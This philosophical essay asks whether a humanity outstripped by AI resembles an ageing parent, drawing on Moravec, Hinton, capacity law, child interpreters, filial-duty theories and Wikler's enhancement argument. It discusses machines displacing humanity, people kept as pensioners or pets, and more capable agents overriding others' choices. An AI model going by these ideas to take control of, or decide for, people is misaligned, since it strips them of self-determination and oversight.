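# Relative and absolute decline: does a humanity outstripped by AI resemble an elderly parent?

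## The comparison of humanity to an ageing parent, and three ways it may fail

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) compare humanity to an ageing parent. They argue that people made the machines and are bringing them up, that the machines will one day be more capable than people, and that capable children ought to look after their old parents. Most societies have elder-care norms, meaning duties, permissions and expectations about how adult children treat ageing parents. If machines adopted those norms, people might live well beside minds far stronger than their own.

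Elder-care norms grew up around parents who can usually do less than before, do not have many years left, and did not choose to need help. A humanity that machines had overtaken might have none of these features, and it is then unclear which of the children's duties would still apply. The answer matters to people because they would presumably welcome income, respect and company, but might dread paternalism, the overriding of a person's choice for that person's own good. Many families practise it on a parent who can no longer manage money or medicine.

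### Mind children and their retired parents

The idea that people are building their own successors is older than the computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces its history through the novelists Samuel Butler and George Eliot and the playwright Karel Čapek. Some of the early writers welcomed the prospect because the successors, like a child who outlives a parent, would extend humankind's reach beyond its own extinction.

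Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the family language its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that the machines of the day needed the "parental care and hovering attention" that any newborn needs. Within a century, he predicted, they would become as complex as people, and eventually surpass anything people know. The human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) describes the chart on which he based the forecast. Moravec put the brain's capacity at ten trillion operations a second, collected estimates of how much computation a dollar had bought at various dates, and extended the trend until machines matched humans in 2028. In the 1990s he gave dates nearer 2040.

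In Moravec's account, culture had so far needed human bodies to carry it, but would soon pass from one generation of machines to the next without them. Calling the machines children made this displacement look like inheritance, because someone who thinks of them as offspring can see the family line continuing. This leaves open what happens to the parents, a question Moravec turned to in the years after the book.

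Moravec's answer was to extend pensions to everyone, as he explained in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* (about 1993). The American social security system was already running short of workers to pay for its retirees, so the government would have to top it up from general revenue, including taxes on companies. It could then lower the retirement age in stages as automation shut people out of work, until the age reached zero and "we will retire the entire human race". Moravec said he saw no alternative, because there was no point in pushing people to work harder when "even at their best, they are no match for these wonderful machines". Unlike ordinary pensioners, who stop work because they are past their best or because an employer assumes so, Moravec's would stop in their prime.

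Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, supplied the economics. Robots take over farming and manufacturing, and people live by selling services to one another. But the service workers must still buy food and goods from industries that no longer employ anyone, and robots do not spend money on amusements, so money flows into the industries and hardly any flows back. At the extreme, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford. A majority with votes would not put up with this, Moravec thought, and would tax the robot firms to pay everyone an income. The money could go out under another name, but he preferred to call it a pension, since he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". (The economist Robin Hanson also casts people as retirees.)

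In Moravec's 1994 scheme, the robot firms support humans because humans control the law, not out of gratitude. Only humans vote, and their main job as voters is to protect the pension. Human rules are built into the firms' own motives, law-abiding firms help to suppress the others, and a firm that strays faces fines or dissolution. Elderly parents who depend on their children have no such control over them, so the comparison fits poorly. While voters keep this power, their income does not depend on filial duty. If they lost it, the pension would need some other basis, and the comparison with parents and children would have to explain why the firms should keep paying, which it does not have to do in the 1994 account.

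By the end of the decade the parents' position looked weaker. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on Moravec's second book, *Robot*, reports the same long retirement, beginning as early as 2050, and the same description of machines as "children of our minds". But in this version people own the robot corporations only nominally, and may sink to the status of animals in a nature preserve, or of pets. A well-kept pet has food, shelter, medical care and affection, so if the machines provided only those, nobody could tell from the treatment whether they regarded people as parents or as pets.

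### Elders and infants

Confucius said that feeding one's parents is not enough, because people feed their dogs and horses too; filial piety also takes respect. Nicolas Berggruen, the publisher of Noema Magazine, applies this remark to AI in *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?* He proposes instilling filial piety in AIs as a way to keep humanity safe, so that they will sometimes turn "to their elders for wisdom, guidance" and love.

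Grown children often have good reason to ask an old parent's advice, even when they think faster, because the parent has lived through things they have not. People may not have similar advice to offer a superintelligence, which might know their history better than they do. Berggruen seems to see this difficulty, since he wants the attachment to last even if the AIs believe they need nothing more from their parents. But then the AIs' respect must rest on something other than useful advice, and he does not say what.

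Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reverses the comparison by making the machine the parent. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, dates the idea to Hinton's keynote at the Ai4 conference in August 2025, which called for giving AI "maternal instincts", and finds it again in his 2026 Gödel Lecture in Vienna. A mother looks after a baby that has no power to make her do so, and people would be in roughly the baby's position. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really", and added, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." The proposal depends on two claims. The first is that capability and care are separable, so a designer may add care to a capable system. The second is that a caring system would not want to switch off its care, even though it could.

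Balogh replies that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, because someone has to teach it to care. He built a small simulated world in which people grow thirsty and ask for water. A "mother" network trains a "child" network to judge which actions harm people, and a veto stops the child from acting against that judgement. Once the mother was gone, child networks with the protections in place caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, although their own tasks sometimes earned them more reward than helping. This gives some support to the claim that care and capability are separable, but the simulated world had only twenty-seven predefined types of situation and action. Balogh reports no general result on whether a system would choose to keep caring. The trials also did not measure whether the child had become more capable than its mother, so they do not test the situation that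 Hinton fears.

*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arrives at the same reversal because of a different worry. The worry is that children come after their parents, so anyone who calls AI the child has half accepted that it will replace humanity. The author describes the post as "riffing" and offers no evidence that the image has this effect on people, though the phrase "usurped by its own artificial progeny" is a fair example of the thinking the post describes. A good parent, by contrast, protects children while they make small mistakes, respects values that differ from its own, and removes supports as they grow more competent.

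The reversed picture fits that last habit badly. A human child starts far behind its parents and catches up in about twenty years, and the parents' authority lapses as the gap closes. If machines keep improving, the gap between them and humanity widens, so a machine parent that waited for people to catch up before letting them run their own affairs would never let them. Humanity also has a history of running its own affairs. An elderly parent has one too, but an infant doesn't, so the comparison to an ageing parent is still worth testing.

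### Absolute and relative decline

Suppose a single score could measure ability, and people score 100 while a machine scores 50. Some years later, people still score 100 and the machine scores 1,000. People can do every task they could do before, but they have gone from twice the machine's score to a tenth of it. This is relative decline, in which someone's ability stays the same or grows, but others' ability grows faster. In absolute decline, someone can do less than they could before.

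A mother whose score drops from 100 to 5, beside a son who stays at 50, goes through exactly the same change of ratio.

| | Scores before | Scores after | Ratio before | Ratio after | Change in own ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and a machine | 100 and 50 | 100 and 1,000 | 2 | 0.1 | none |
| People who improve, and a machine | 100 and 50 | 150 and 1,000 | 2 | 0.15 | gain of 50 |
| A mother and her son | 100 and 50 | 5 and 50 | 2 | 0.1 | loss of 95 |

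We therefore cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the decline is relative or absolute, and it matters whether a given duty depends on the ratio or on the weaker party's own score. A son drives his mother to the doctor because she can no longer drive. If she drives as well as ever and he has merely become a racing driver, he no longer has that reason, although the gap between them may be just as great. Other duties might depend on the ratio. Perhaps anyone vastly more able than a relative owes that relative some help, whatever the relative can do alone.

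A single score is a simplification, since machines are now ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. Computers have been ahead at chess, among other intellectual work, since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and robots can now run a half marathon faster than a person. But in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg said in May 2026 that robots do not come close to human dexterity. At a conference he had just attended, most of the thousands of robotics engineers present voted against the proposition that humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. The comparison with an elderly parent therefore concerns what would follow if machines came to outstrip humanity in everything, which is a supposition about the future.

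### What an old parent has that humanity might lack

Moravec is now old himself. Infobae, citing a profile in New York magazine, reports that he is in a retirement community in Pennsylvania, where severe myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, keeps him in a reclining chair for most of the day. He talks to ChatGPT, calls himself a spectator, and thinks his 1988 forecast is more or less on course. Illness has left him unable to do things he once could, but the retired humanity he described in a 1994 talk does not lose abilities in this way. It may improve its health, strength, intelligence and lifespan, within "broad human bounds", while the machines move ahead.

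Although human abilities need not shrink, they still might. People who hand a task to machines may lose the skill through lack of practice, and Moravec's pensioners, whom he likens to the idle rich, would have little reason to practise. Relative decline could then cause absolute decline. Evidence of how often this happens comes partly from people who already work alongside better machines.

Humanity may also differ from an elderly parent in not being near death. Families who give up time and money for an old parent usually know that the need will end after some years. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, discusses why it ends. Better health care had raised life expectancy a great deal since 1900, but survival curves still dropped sharply near 115 years. Natural selection favours the genes of those who leave the most descendants, so it does not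 usually lengthen life beyond the time that adults need to care for their young, and it may even favour offspring who do not have to compete with living parents. This reasoning applies to individual organisms and sets no date for the end of a population. Humanity may well die out one day, but not of old age, so children who took on its support could not count on the burden ending. An open-ended burden is heavier than one of ten years, and arguably the same grounds do not oblige anyone to bear it.

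It is less clear whether the comparison fails on choice. Few parents choose to become frail. In Moravec's talk, anyone may leave by becoming a robot or growing past the human limits. Those who do must give up legal standing as a human, the vote, the subsidised income and residence on Earth, and they receive a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space. Those who remain on the pension have, in a sense, chosen it. But leaving is dangerous, since humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before they go are likely to fall prey to whatever is already out there. Neither option lets people earn their living as before, because the machines have ended that without their consent. Shortly before describing this choice, Moravec had told Blair that there was no alternative to retirement. Both statements can be true, because people would choose how to live after losing their economic place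 but would not choose to lose it.

Humanity could also choose to hand over control to AIs, and an essay from Forethought discusses whether it should. The essay addresses the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people or gradually disempower them, which might mean losing a share of influence while staying well off, or losing the means to live. According to the essay, one drawback of short-term measures to prevent a handover is that they make it less likely ever to happen. If people did hand over control knowingly, they might be more like clients who hire a manager and can set terms than like parents who have grown frail.

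The comparison also likens a population to a single person, and this fourth difference underlies the other three. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) noticed that if people could copy their minds into machines, as Moravec expected, each individual might become deathless while "man in the aggregate" vanished. In the more familiar case, every human being ages and dies, but humanity remains as able as before. A retired humanity would include elderly parents who needed nursing, but also athletes and toddlers.

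The comparison is hard to apply to people born into dependence on machines. In Moravec's scheme, as Wired reported it in 1995 and Elon University later recorded it, "retirement can begin at birth". A child who retires at birth has not declined in any sense and has brought up no machine. Many people think that children owe their parents care in return for their upbringing. If machines owed something on that ground, they would owe it to the generation that made them, or perhaps to the few thousand people who did the work. Extending the obligation to that generation's great-grandchildren would take a further argument. Consent raises the same problem, because one electorate may vote for dependence, but people born afterwards will not have agreed to it.

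### Taking the features away

An ordinary elderly parent has all the features at once, so finding out which feature supports which duty requires cases that lack some of them. A mother whose children have overtaken her, unlike one who is losing her mental capacity, is in relative decline but not absolute decline. The same is true of unenhanced people in a society where others have enhanced their minds. The Native American nations that American law treated as wards were whole populations, and did not choose their guardian. Go players and doctors alongside better machines show whether people who fall behind also lose ability. Working horses were as strong as ever when engines replaced them. Care-home residents have lost abilities, but some of them chose to depend on others and many can still decide how they live. Retirees, and species that outlast their rivals or fail to, raise the question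 of support with no expected end. The question in each case is which duties disappear along with the missing feature and which remain.

No comparison isolates the effect of decline. The United States had taken most of the nations' land, and a horse cannot agree to anything, so a duty may be absent from those cases for other reasons. A duty that holds in several cases with little else in common is better evidence than one that holds in a single case.

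## Two parents: one losing mental capacity, one overtaken by her children

Two mothers each have a daughter who opens her mother's post, deals with her bank and goes with her to the doctor. The first mother has dementia and can no longer do these things herself, though she could ten years ago. The second can do everything she could before she emigrated as an adult, but she speaks little of her new country's language, which her daughter learned at school. The daughters' work looks the same, but only the first daughter is likely ever to gain a legal power to decide for her mother. The reasons for that difference help to separate the parts of elder care that respond to decline from the parts that would exist without it.

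### Who decides for a mother with dementia

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the rules. Suppose the mother with dementia wants to stay in her own house, and her daughter thinks she should move into a care home. The daughter must start by presuming that her mother has the capacity to make this decision. Anyone who claims otherwise must establish it on the balance of probabilities, and cannot do so merely by pointing to the mother's age, appearance, diagnosis or odd habits. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her do so. Examples in the Act's explanatory notes include finding somewhere she feels comfortable and asking an expert to help her express her views. An unwise choice does not disprove capacity either, since the mother may care more about living in her own home than about being safe.

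If doubts remain, someone assesses her. For everyday matters this can be a relative or a friend, according to Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental-health charity, while consent to medical treatment may call for a doctor. The assessor has to find out whether she can do four things with the decision about the care home:

1. She has to understand the relevant information, including what is likely to follow from moving, from staying and from making no decision. It is enough if she understands an explanation suited to her, in simple words or pictures.
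2. She has to retain the information. Remembering it for only a short time does not by itself count against her.
3. She has to use or weigh it in reaching her decision.
4. She has to communicate the decision, by speech, by signs or even by blinking.

A mother who cannot do one or more of these things is unable to make the decision, but she lacks capacity under the Act only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. A finding that she lacks capacity applies only to that decision at that time, so she may be unable to decide about the care home but still able to choose her own clothes and visitors.

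If she does lack capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests, which leaves less discretion than it sounds. The daughter must consider whether and when her mother might regain capacity, encourage her to take part as fully as possible, and take account of her past and present wishes and the values that would have guided her. She must also consider whether a less restrictive arrangement would do. She may restrain her mother only to prevent harm to her mother, and only in proportion to how likely and serious that harm is.

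The assessor judges the mother's capacity without comparing her abilities with her daughter's. As long as the mother can weigh the information, even slowly and rather badly, her daughter gains no authority by weighing it brilliantly. A daughter of ordinary judgement may decide for her only if she cannot weigh it at all. On this threshold view of competence, a person may decide for herself once her abilities are sufficient, however able other people are. The assessor can still introduce a comparison by accident, because they have only their own sense of good reasoning to go by and may mistake a strange conclusion for an inability to reason. The rule about unwise choices gives some protection against that mistake.

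Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, discuss a similar test that is widely accepted in the United States. Patients must be able to communicate a choice, understand the information, appreciate what it means for their own situation, and reason about their options. Bromwich and Millum think this standard is too demanding for minor decisions. Their invented patient Medhi, who has moderate dementia, has given blood for many years and wants to do so again. The donation centre now also collects plasma, and he cannot remember the difference long enough to compare the two. Under the American test, he cannot consent to giving blood. But if patients only had to still value things, Medhi could also consent to joining an early trial meant to find out how toxic a leukaemia drug is, even though he believes the drug will cure him.

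They split competence in two. The power to give consent depends on the capacity to value things, while the claim against paternalism depends on the capacity to be responsible for one's decisions, which takes much greater cognitive ability. They apply this to Donna Rayhons, an Iowa woman with severe Alzheimer's disease, whose husband stood trial for allegedly having sex with her in her nursing home. (The court acquitted him because the prosecution could not prove that they had had sex.) If she still valued things, she could consent. But she had plausibly lost the capacity for responsibility, and if so, her carers had a duty to judge whether sex with her husband was in her overall interests. On this account, a parent may lose her claim against paternalism and still have a real say in her life, and neither capacity depends on how well her carers reason.

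These tests do depend on the outside world in one respect, because a harder decision requires a person to understand more. A pension scheme could become so complicated that a woman who once managed it no longer can, although her mind is as good as ever. Under the English Act the decision would still be hers, because the cause is the scheme and not her brain. The cause plausibly matters, even though she can't follow the scheme either way, because the remedies differ. Someone can explain the scheme to her, whereas no explanation may be enough for a person with advanced dementia. That reason holds only as long as explanations succeed, and philosophers dispute whether the required level of ability should rise as other people become more able.

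### A mother whose children interpret for her

The emigrant mother already has this problem, because the institutions around her require an ability she never used to need. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF. Many immigrant families rely on their children to interpret, which psychologists call language brokering. *Cultural Brokering in Immigrant Families* (Subramoney, Walle and colleagues, 2025) notes that some children start as young as five.

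Subramoney and colleagues describe young people who help their parents with more than language. They also guide them through procedures, such as opening a bank account or applying for medical insurance, and sometimes explain emotions, as when a teenager tells a parent that a friend's smile signals warmth and not arrogance. They show their parents how to use social media or stream a television programme, which also happens in families that have never emigrated. Those parents have stayed where they were while the technology around them changed, which is closer to the position of a humanity overtaken by machines. But the children's lead is much narrower than the machines' would be. The children are ahead in a language and some procedures, and their parents probably know more than they do about most other things.

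A parent overtaken by her children can still make decisions, but her children sometimes make them for her. In *Hidden care*, Narchal and Hembrow (2024) interviewed fourteen people in Sydney who had begun interpreting for their parents between the ages of seven and sixteen. Several had ended up making their parents' choices. Ray, aged 24, decided how much to offer when his parents bought a house, because he understood the market better than they did. Alexa, aged 49, said that she had to decide about "everything" and that her parents just went along with it. Some of this may be sensible delegation, since a client who trusts her solicitor to handle a purchase still controls her life as long as she can take the matter back.

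The way the interpreters handled bad news is harder to defend. All of them reported softening or reshaping distressing information to protect their parents, and some withheld it altogether. When Helen's mother was diagnosed with cancer, Helen told her it was the best cancer she could possibly have and did not tell her it had spread. Dina's father was refusing a treatment his children wanted him to have. Dina played down the risks, and she and her brothers agreed to "just tell him what we wanted him to know". She did it because she wanted him to live longer, but remembering how inaccurate she had been still troubled her.

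This is paternalism towards a man who, as far as Dina's account shows, had nothing wrong with his mind. She needed no legal power to do it, because her father relied on her to tell him what the doctors said. We can't tell how common such conduct is from fourteen volunteers, half of them of Lebanese background and most recalling their childhoods. But their accounts show how a child's greater ability can turn into control over a parent without anyone deciding that the parent is unfit.

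Psychologists have had two main theories about how a child's interpreting affects a family. According to the first, frequent interpreting gives the child too much power and undermines the parent's authority, a kind of role reversal known as parentification. According to the second, interpreting is an ordinary way of helping out, and brings parents and children closer. Shen, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Language Brokering and Immigrant-Origin Youth’s Well-Being*, tested the theories by pooling 65 studies, with 17,791 participants whose average age was nearly 17. They looked at how often young people interpreted and how they felt about it. The figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

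| | Interpreting often | Positive feelings about interpreting | Negative feelings about interpreting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good family relationships | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Social and emotional well-being | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Stress from living between two cultures | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

How often young people interpret accounts for only about one per cent of the variation in their family relationships (a correlation of −0.10). That figure averages the bad and good sides of family life. When Shen and colleagues separated the two, frequent interpreting went with more conflict and similar troubles (0.22), but had practically no relationship with warmth and closeness (0.01). A girl who interprets every day may quarrel with her parents more than one who interprets now and then, yet be just as attached to them.

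Shen and colleagues take this as support for the theory of parentification. The support seems modest, because quarrelling with one's parents is different from being in charge of them, and the study mainly pooled measures of conflict, hostility, warmth and bonding. It also found a correlation of −0.26 between frequency of interpreting and family relationships among young people of European origin, but none among Latinos. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger Latino communities in the United States offer more help outside the family. If so, some of the damage comes from having nobody else to turn to, and less of it from the reversal of roles. Causes are hard to establish because 59 of the 65 studies were cross-sectional. As Subramoney and colleagues point out, unhappy families may also find interpreting more unpleasant.

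The people in Sydney mostly described good relationships with their parents. Nadine said that interpreting had strengthened the connection, because she had once needed her parents and later they needed her. Alexa said, "I feel like they're my children", but most of the others did not think of themselves as carers and thought they were doing what sons and daughters do.

### An interpreter in place of a child

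Texas Signal's *Outsourced To Kids* recounts how Onelia Navarro, at eleven, had to tell her Spanish-speaking parents that she might not survive her own operation. The hospital had provided no interpreter because, as she later wrote, the staff thought she could handle it.

American regulations now forbid hospitals to rely on a child to interpret in nearly all circumstances. The rules were issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which prohibits discrimination in health care, and the text in force on 20 July 2026 is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A hospital must offer a free qualified interpreter to any patient who needs one. It may use a child only in an emergency that threatens someone's safety, while it looks for a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or supplement what the child conveyed. The rules for adult relatives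 are slightly looser. A patient may ask for her grown-up daughter to interpret, but she has to ask with a qualified interpreter present and her daughter out of the room, so that the daughter cannot make the request for her.

Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that a qualified interpreter must know both languages, keep confidences, and interpret accurately and impartially, without changing, omitting or adding anything, while preserving the speaker's tone and emotional level. Helen and Dina broke most of these requirements out of love. A stranger with no stake in the outcome is more likely to let the patient make her own choice.

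According to Shen and colleagues, the usual argument for restricting the use of children as interpreters is that interpreting harms them. Their own averages support this only weakly, although an average can hide individual children who are terrified. But the regulation has a second purpose, which would remain even if no child suffered. Language assistance must protect the patient's "independent decision-making ability". The mother doesn't speak English, so the hospital supplies an interpreter, and she keeps authority over her treatment. She may refuse the interpreter, but the hospital still cannot use her child instead.

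The capacity test in English law leads to the same result for her. Speaking little English is not an impairment of the mind or brain, and the law treats a person as able to understand information if she can understand it when it is explained in a way that suits her circumstances, such as in her own language. She would keep her right to decide even if her children became professors of medicine.

Hospitals do not always comply. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* summarises a report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, which lists reliance on relatives and children among the continuing problems. Among adults with limited English who had used health care in the previous three years, 48% had faced at least one language barrier. Enforcement may also weaken. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*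 (2026) discusses a new rule under which the US health department no longer treats a practice's unequal effects as grounds for finding discrimination under Title VI, the 1964 civil-rights law that also protects people with limited English. Section 1557 has its own regulations, but a hospital that neglects to provide interpreters without meaning to discriminate may now face less legal risk under Title VI.

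The regulation also requires a qualified human translator to review a hospital's machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights or when accuracy is essential. This safeguard works because many people besides the patient's children can read both languages. If machines had outstripped humans in everything, there might be nobody able to do the reviewing. People who could not follow a decision without a machine's explanation could ask a second machine to check the first, but they would still be relying on a machine. They would be more like Dina's father, who could not tell what his daughter had left out, than like a patient with a professional interpreter.

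### What has to be true before a duty applies

Some elder-care norms, such as deciding for a parent, supervising her and hiding the car keys, apply because she has lost an ability. Others, such as putting her comfort ahead of a long course of treatment and helping her settle her affairs, apply because she has little time left. Her children should also respect her, consult her, keep her company and show gratitude because she is their parent, whatever her condition. The table groups the norms by these three reasons and shows which apply to each of the two mothers, assuming the emigrant is in her forties and in good health.

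| Duty | What triggers it | Mother with dementia | Mother whose children interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding for her | Lost ability | Yes, where she lacks capacity | No |
| Supervising her | Lost ability | Yes, as far as her safety requires | No |
| Putting comfort first | Approaching death | Yes, in the last stage | No |
| Settling her affairs | Approaching death | Yes, and early, while she can take part | Not yet |
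| Respecting her | The relationship | Yes | Yes |
| Consulting her | The relationship | Yes, as far as she can answer | Yes |
| Keeping her company | The relationship | Yes | Yes |
| Gratitude | The relationship | Yes | Yes |

Interpreting is missing from the table because it fits none of the triggers. The emigrant mother needs help, but she has lost no capacity, is not dying, and would need an interpreter even if she had no children. She needs help because her surroundings require more than she can do, which can happen either because her abilities decline or because the requirements increase. Dementia makes this hard to see because the need for help and the loss of capacity tend to arrive together, whereas the emigrant has only the need. An overtaken parent may have a strong claim to assistance, but that doesn't give anyone the right to decide for her.

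The duties that go with approaching death transfer worst. The *Analects*, a collection of sayings by Confucius and his disciples, advises children to keep their parents' ages in mind, as a cause both for joy and for fear (4.21). This is usually read as joy that the parents have lived so long and fear that they may not live much longer. Without that fear, a child has less reason to visit this month rather than next year. Some of these duties would even be wrong to apply to a healthy parent. Choosing comfort over treatment is kind when treatment could add only a few bad weeks, but it would be neglect if the patient were a woman of forty-five. Humanity has no known natural lifespan, so machines that kept people comfortable but gave up on improving their future would be closer to neglecting them than to caring for them well.

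Children owe their mother respect whether or not she has lost mental capacity or they have overtaken her. In Analects 2.7, the source of the remark about dogs and horses that Berggruen applies to AI, Confucius asks children to give their parents reverence as well as food. The passage doesn't require the parent to be frail, so it applies equally to both mothers. For the mother with dementia, the law preserves part of this reverence by requiring that her wishes be considered even after she has lost the power to decide.

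In passage 4.18, a child whose parents are making a mistake should object gently and, if they do not listen, remain reverent and bear the strain without complaint. Translators disagree about one clause. In D. C. Lau's version the child must not become disobedient, while in James Legge's the child does not give up the purpose, which suggests trying again later. In both versions the child may well be right, and may be cleverer than the parents, but the parents still decide and the child can only try to persuade them.

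Dina could have followed this advice by telling her father the true risks, saying she thought he should take them because she wanted him around for longer, and then accepting his answer, perhaps returning to the subject a week later. By giving him a false account, she took away the choice that remonstrating would have left him. For the mother with dementia, the advice may stop working altogether, because persuasion requires someone who can weigh reasons. When she can't, repeated argument may only upset her.

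Duties that rest on the relationship can therefore still require some ability from the parent, and the overtaken mother can receive more of them than the mother with dementia can. People consult a parent both because she may know something useful and because the matter is her own or concerns the family she belongs to. The first reason weakens as her children learn more, but the second still gives the emigrant mother a say in her family's move to another town, even if her daughter knows far more about the housing market.

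### What only a child can give

Simon Keller's *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006) compares four explanations of why grown children have duties to their parents. On the debt theory, children owe their parents repayment for what they spent raising them. On the gratitude theory, children owe their parents appreciation for what they received. On the friendship theory, which Jane English defended in 1979, grown children owe nothing for past sacrifices, and any duties come from the friendship they now have with their parents. Keller thinks these three theories fail because each treats filial duty as a familiar kind of duty from other relationships, which are too unlike the one between parent and child. A borrower who has repaid a loan may walk away and friends may drift apart, but few people think that a son who has repaid the cost of his upbringing is free to stop phoning his mother.

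Keller himself proposes the special-goods theory. Some goods are generic, such as medical care or a lift to the shops, which a person could get from many sources. Others are special, because a parent can get them only from her child, or from hardly anyone else. These include taking part in the life of someone she has brought up, and the sense that something of her will continue in that person. Children have particular duties to their parents because only they can supply these special goods, within a relationship where parents also have special goods to give.

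This agrees rather well with the American rule on interpreters. Accurate interpreting is a generic good, and a professional usually does it better than a daughter. When the hospital provides one, the daughter can sit beside the bed as a daughter. But the two sorts of good can't always be separated so easily. Interpreting was one way Nadine was close to her parents, and a hospital that replaced her might have taken away something she and her parents valued. That may be a reason to let a patient request an adult relative, as the regulation does.

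The theory also explains filial duties without appealing to decline. A healthy mother of forty-five has as much interest in her daughter's company and news as a mother with dementia does, and arguably gets more out of them. But the theory explains little about generic care. If machines supported humanity with food, medicine and income, they would be supplying generic goods, and only their ability would explain why no one else could supply as much. To have filial duties in Keller's sense, machines would need to offer something that was valuable to people because it came from their offspring. Moravec thought they could offer the continuation of the human line. People who see machines as products and not as descendants would not get that from them.

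### Whether gratitude has anything to rest on

Andrew, one of the interpreters in Sydney, called his work "a way to give back to them for giving me this life". The usual objection to such gratitude is that it presupposes a benefit freely given for the recipient's sake. Parents bring a child into the world without asking it, and usually for reasons of their own. They then have a duty to feed and educate it, and people do not ordinarily owe much to someone who has only done their duty. Some parents also raise children partly to provide for their own old age, which looks more like an investment than a gift.

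Dina's memories lend the objection some support. When she struggled with a technical passage, her father would get frustrated and ask whether she went to school only to help herself. He seems to have thought the whole family should benefit from her education. Alexa, by contrast, said that her parents had gone without so that she could have things. That is more than most parents are obliged to do, and gratitude seems a natural response.

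The objection probably goes too far if it rules out gratitude for anything that was someone's duty. Patients reasonably thank surgeons who were paid and obliged to treat them. A surgeon can also show more patience and kindness than the job requires, and so can a parent. Confucius appeals to ordinary parental care in *Analects* 17.21, where he defends three years of mourning on the grounds that children spend their first three years in their parents' arms. The objection does show that gratitude depends on what the parents did and why, so a neglectful father may have no claim to it, whether he is frail or thriving.

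For that reason, machines would owe humanity less on this ground than most children owe their parents. Companies train AI systems mostly to use or sell them, and it is unclear whether the systems benefit at all, let alone whether any benefit is meant for their own sake. A developer who looked after a system's welfare at some cost to the business would have a better case. The rest of humanity did not do this, and would have to rely on duties of respect or assistance that do not depend on a past gift.

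## Ordinary people among the cognitively enhanced

The mother whose children interpret for her keeps the right to make her own decisions because nothing is wrong with her mind. Now suppose scientists find a way to make some people far cleverer than anyone alive today. Everyone else's mind remains as sound as before, so their decline is purely relative.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that if some people were cognitively enhanced, they could rightly limit the liberties of the rest. If so, a person can lose authority over her own life without losing any ability, and a humanity overtaken by machines could be placed under guardianship even if it could still do everything it used to do.

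### The farm and the city

To protect people with mild intellectual disabilities, other adults often stop them from managing their own money or signing contracts. The usual justification is that people with these disabilities are less intelligent. But an ordinary adult is also less intelligent than a very gifted one, and hardly anyone thinks the gifted may take charge of everyone else's money. In a 1979 paper on paternalism, Wikler asked what could justify treating the two cases differently.

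On the comparative view of competence, a person's right to decide depends on how her abilities compare with those of whoever would decide instead, so gifted people would have a claim to decide for average ones. On the threshold view, which English law follows, they have no such claim, because a person needs only enough ability to make the decision herself. If daily life requires a score of 60 on the relevant abilities and an ordinary adult scores 100, someone who scores 50 cannot manage, but someone who scores 160 has no more authority over her neighbours than the ordinary adult does.

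Wikler returned to the puzzle thirty years later in a chapter of *Human Enhancement*, a collection of essays on using technology to improve human abilities. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the book's next chapter, quotes Wikler's main argument in *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009). Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities often do not feel slow while they live on a farm (or on certain farms), but do as soon as they move to the city. Their minds have not changed, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself, and they can no longer manage. They then need supervision, and others take away some of their rights to protect them from surroundings that have become dangerous for them.

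Enhancement could do the same to people who are now average. An enhanced majority would presumably want contracts, medicines and taxes that made full use of its abilities. If daily life came to require an IQ of 150, a woman with an IQ of 100 would fail the test she used to pass easily.

| Situation | Her score | Other people's score | Score daily life requires | Who decides for her: threshold view | Who decides for her: comparative view |
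|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 60 | She does | She does |
| Others enhanced, daily life unchanged | 100 | 300 | 60 | She does | Others may |
| Others enhanced, daily life made harder | 100 | 300 | 150 | Others may | Others may |
| Nobody enhanced, she develops dementia | 40 | 100 | 60 | Others may | Others may |

The two views disagree only when other people have moved ahead but daily life is no harder than before. Under the threshold view she is protected in that case, but Wikler's example suggests that the protection will not last, because much cleverer people will not go on living by arrangements designed for a score of 60. Once they change the arrangements, her position under the threshold view is the same as that of a woman with dementia.

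Wikler considers whether the enhanced would be within their rights to take away the rights of the others, presumably with humane intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes." In *Human Enhancement*, a review of the collection, Streiffer (2010) calls the chapter depressing. In Streiffer's summary, ordinary people in such a society would have no secure foundation for a right to self-determination on either view of competence, and they might unfairly burden the more intelligent by insisting on such a right.

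The reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. People may decide for themselves only if they can manage in their society without serious harm.
2. A majority may arrange society to suit its own abilities.
3. An enhanced majority would arrange it in such a way that ordinary people could not manage.
4. The enhanced may therefore limit ordinary people's liberties in order to protect them.

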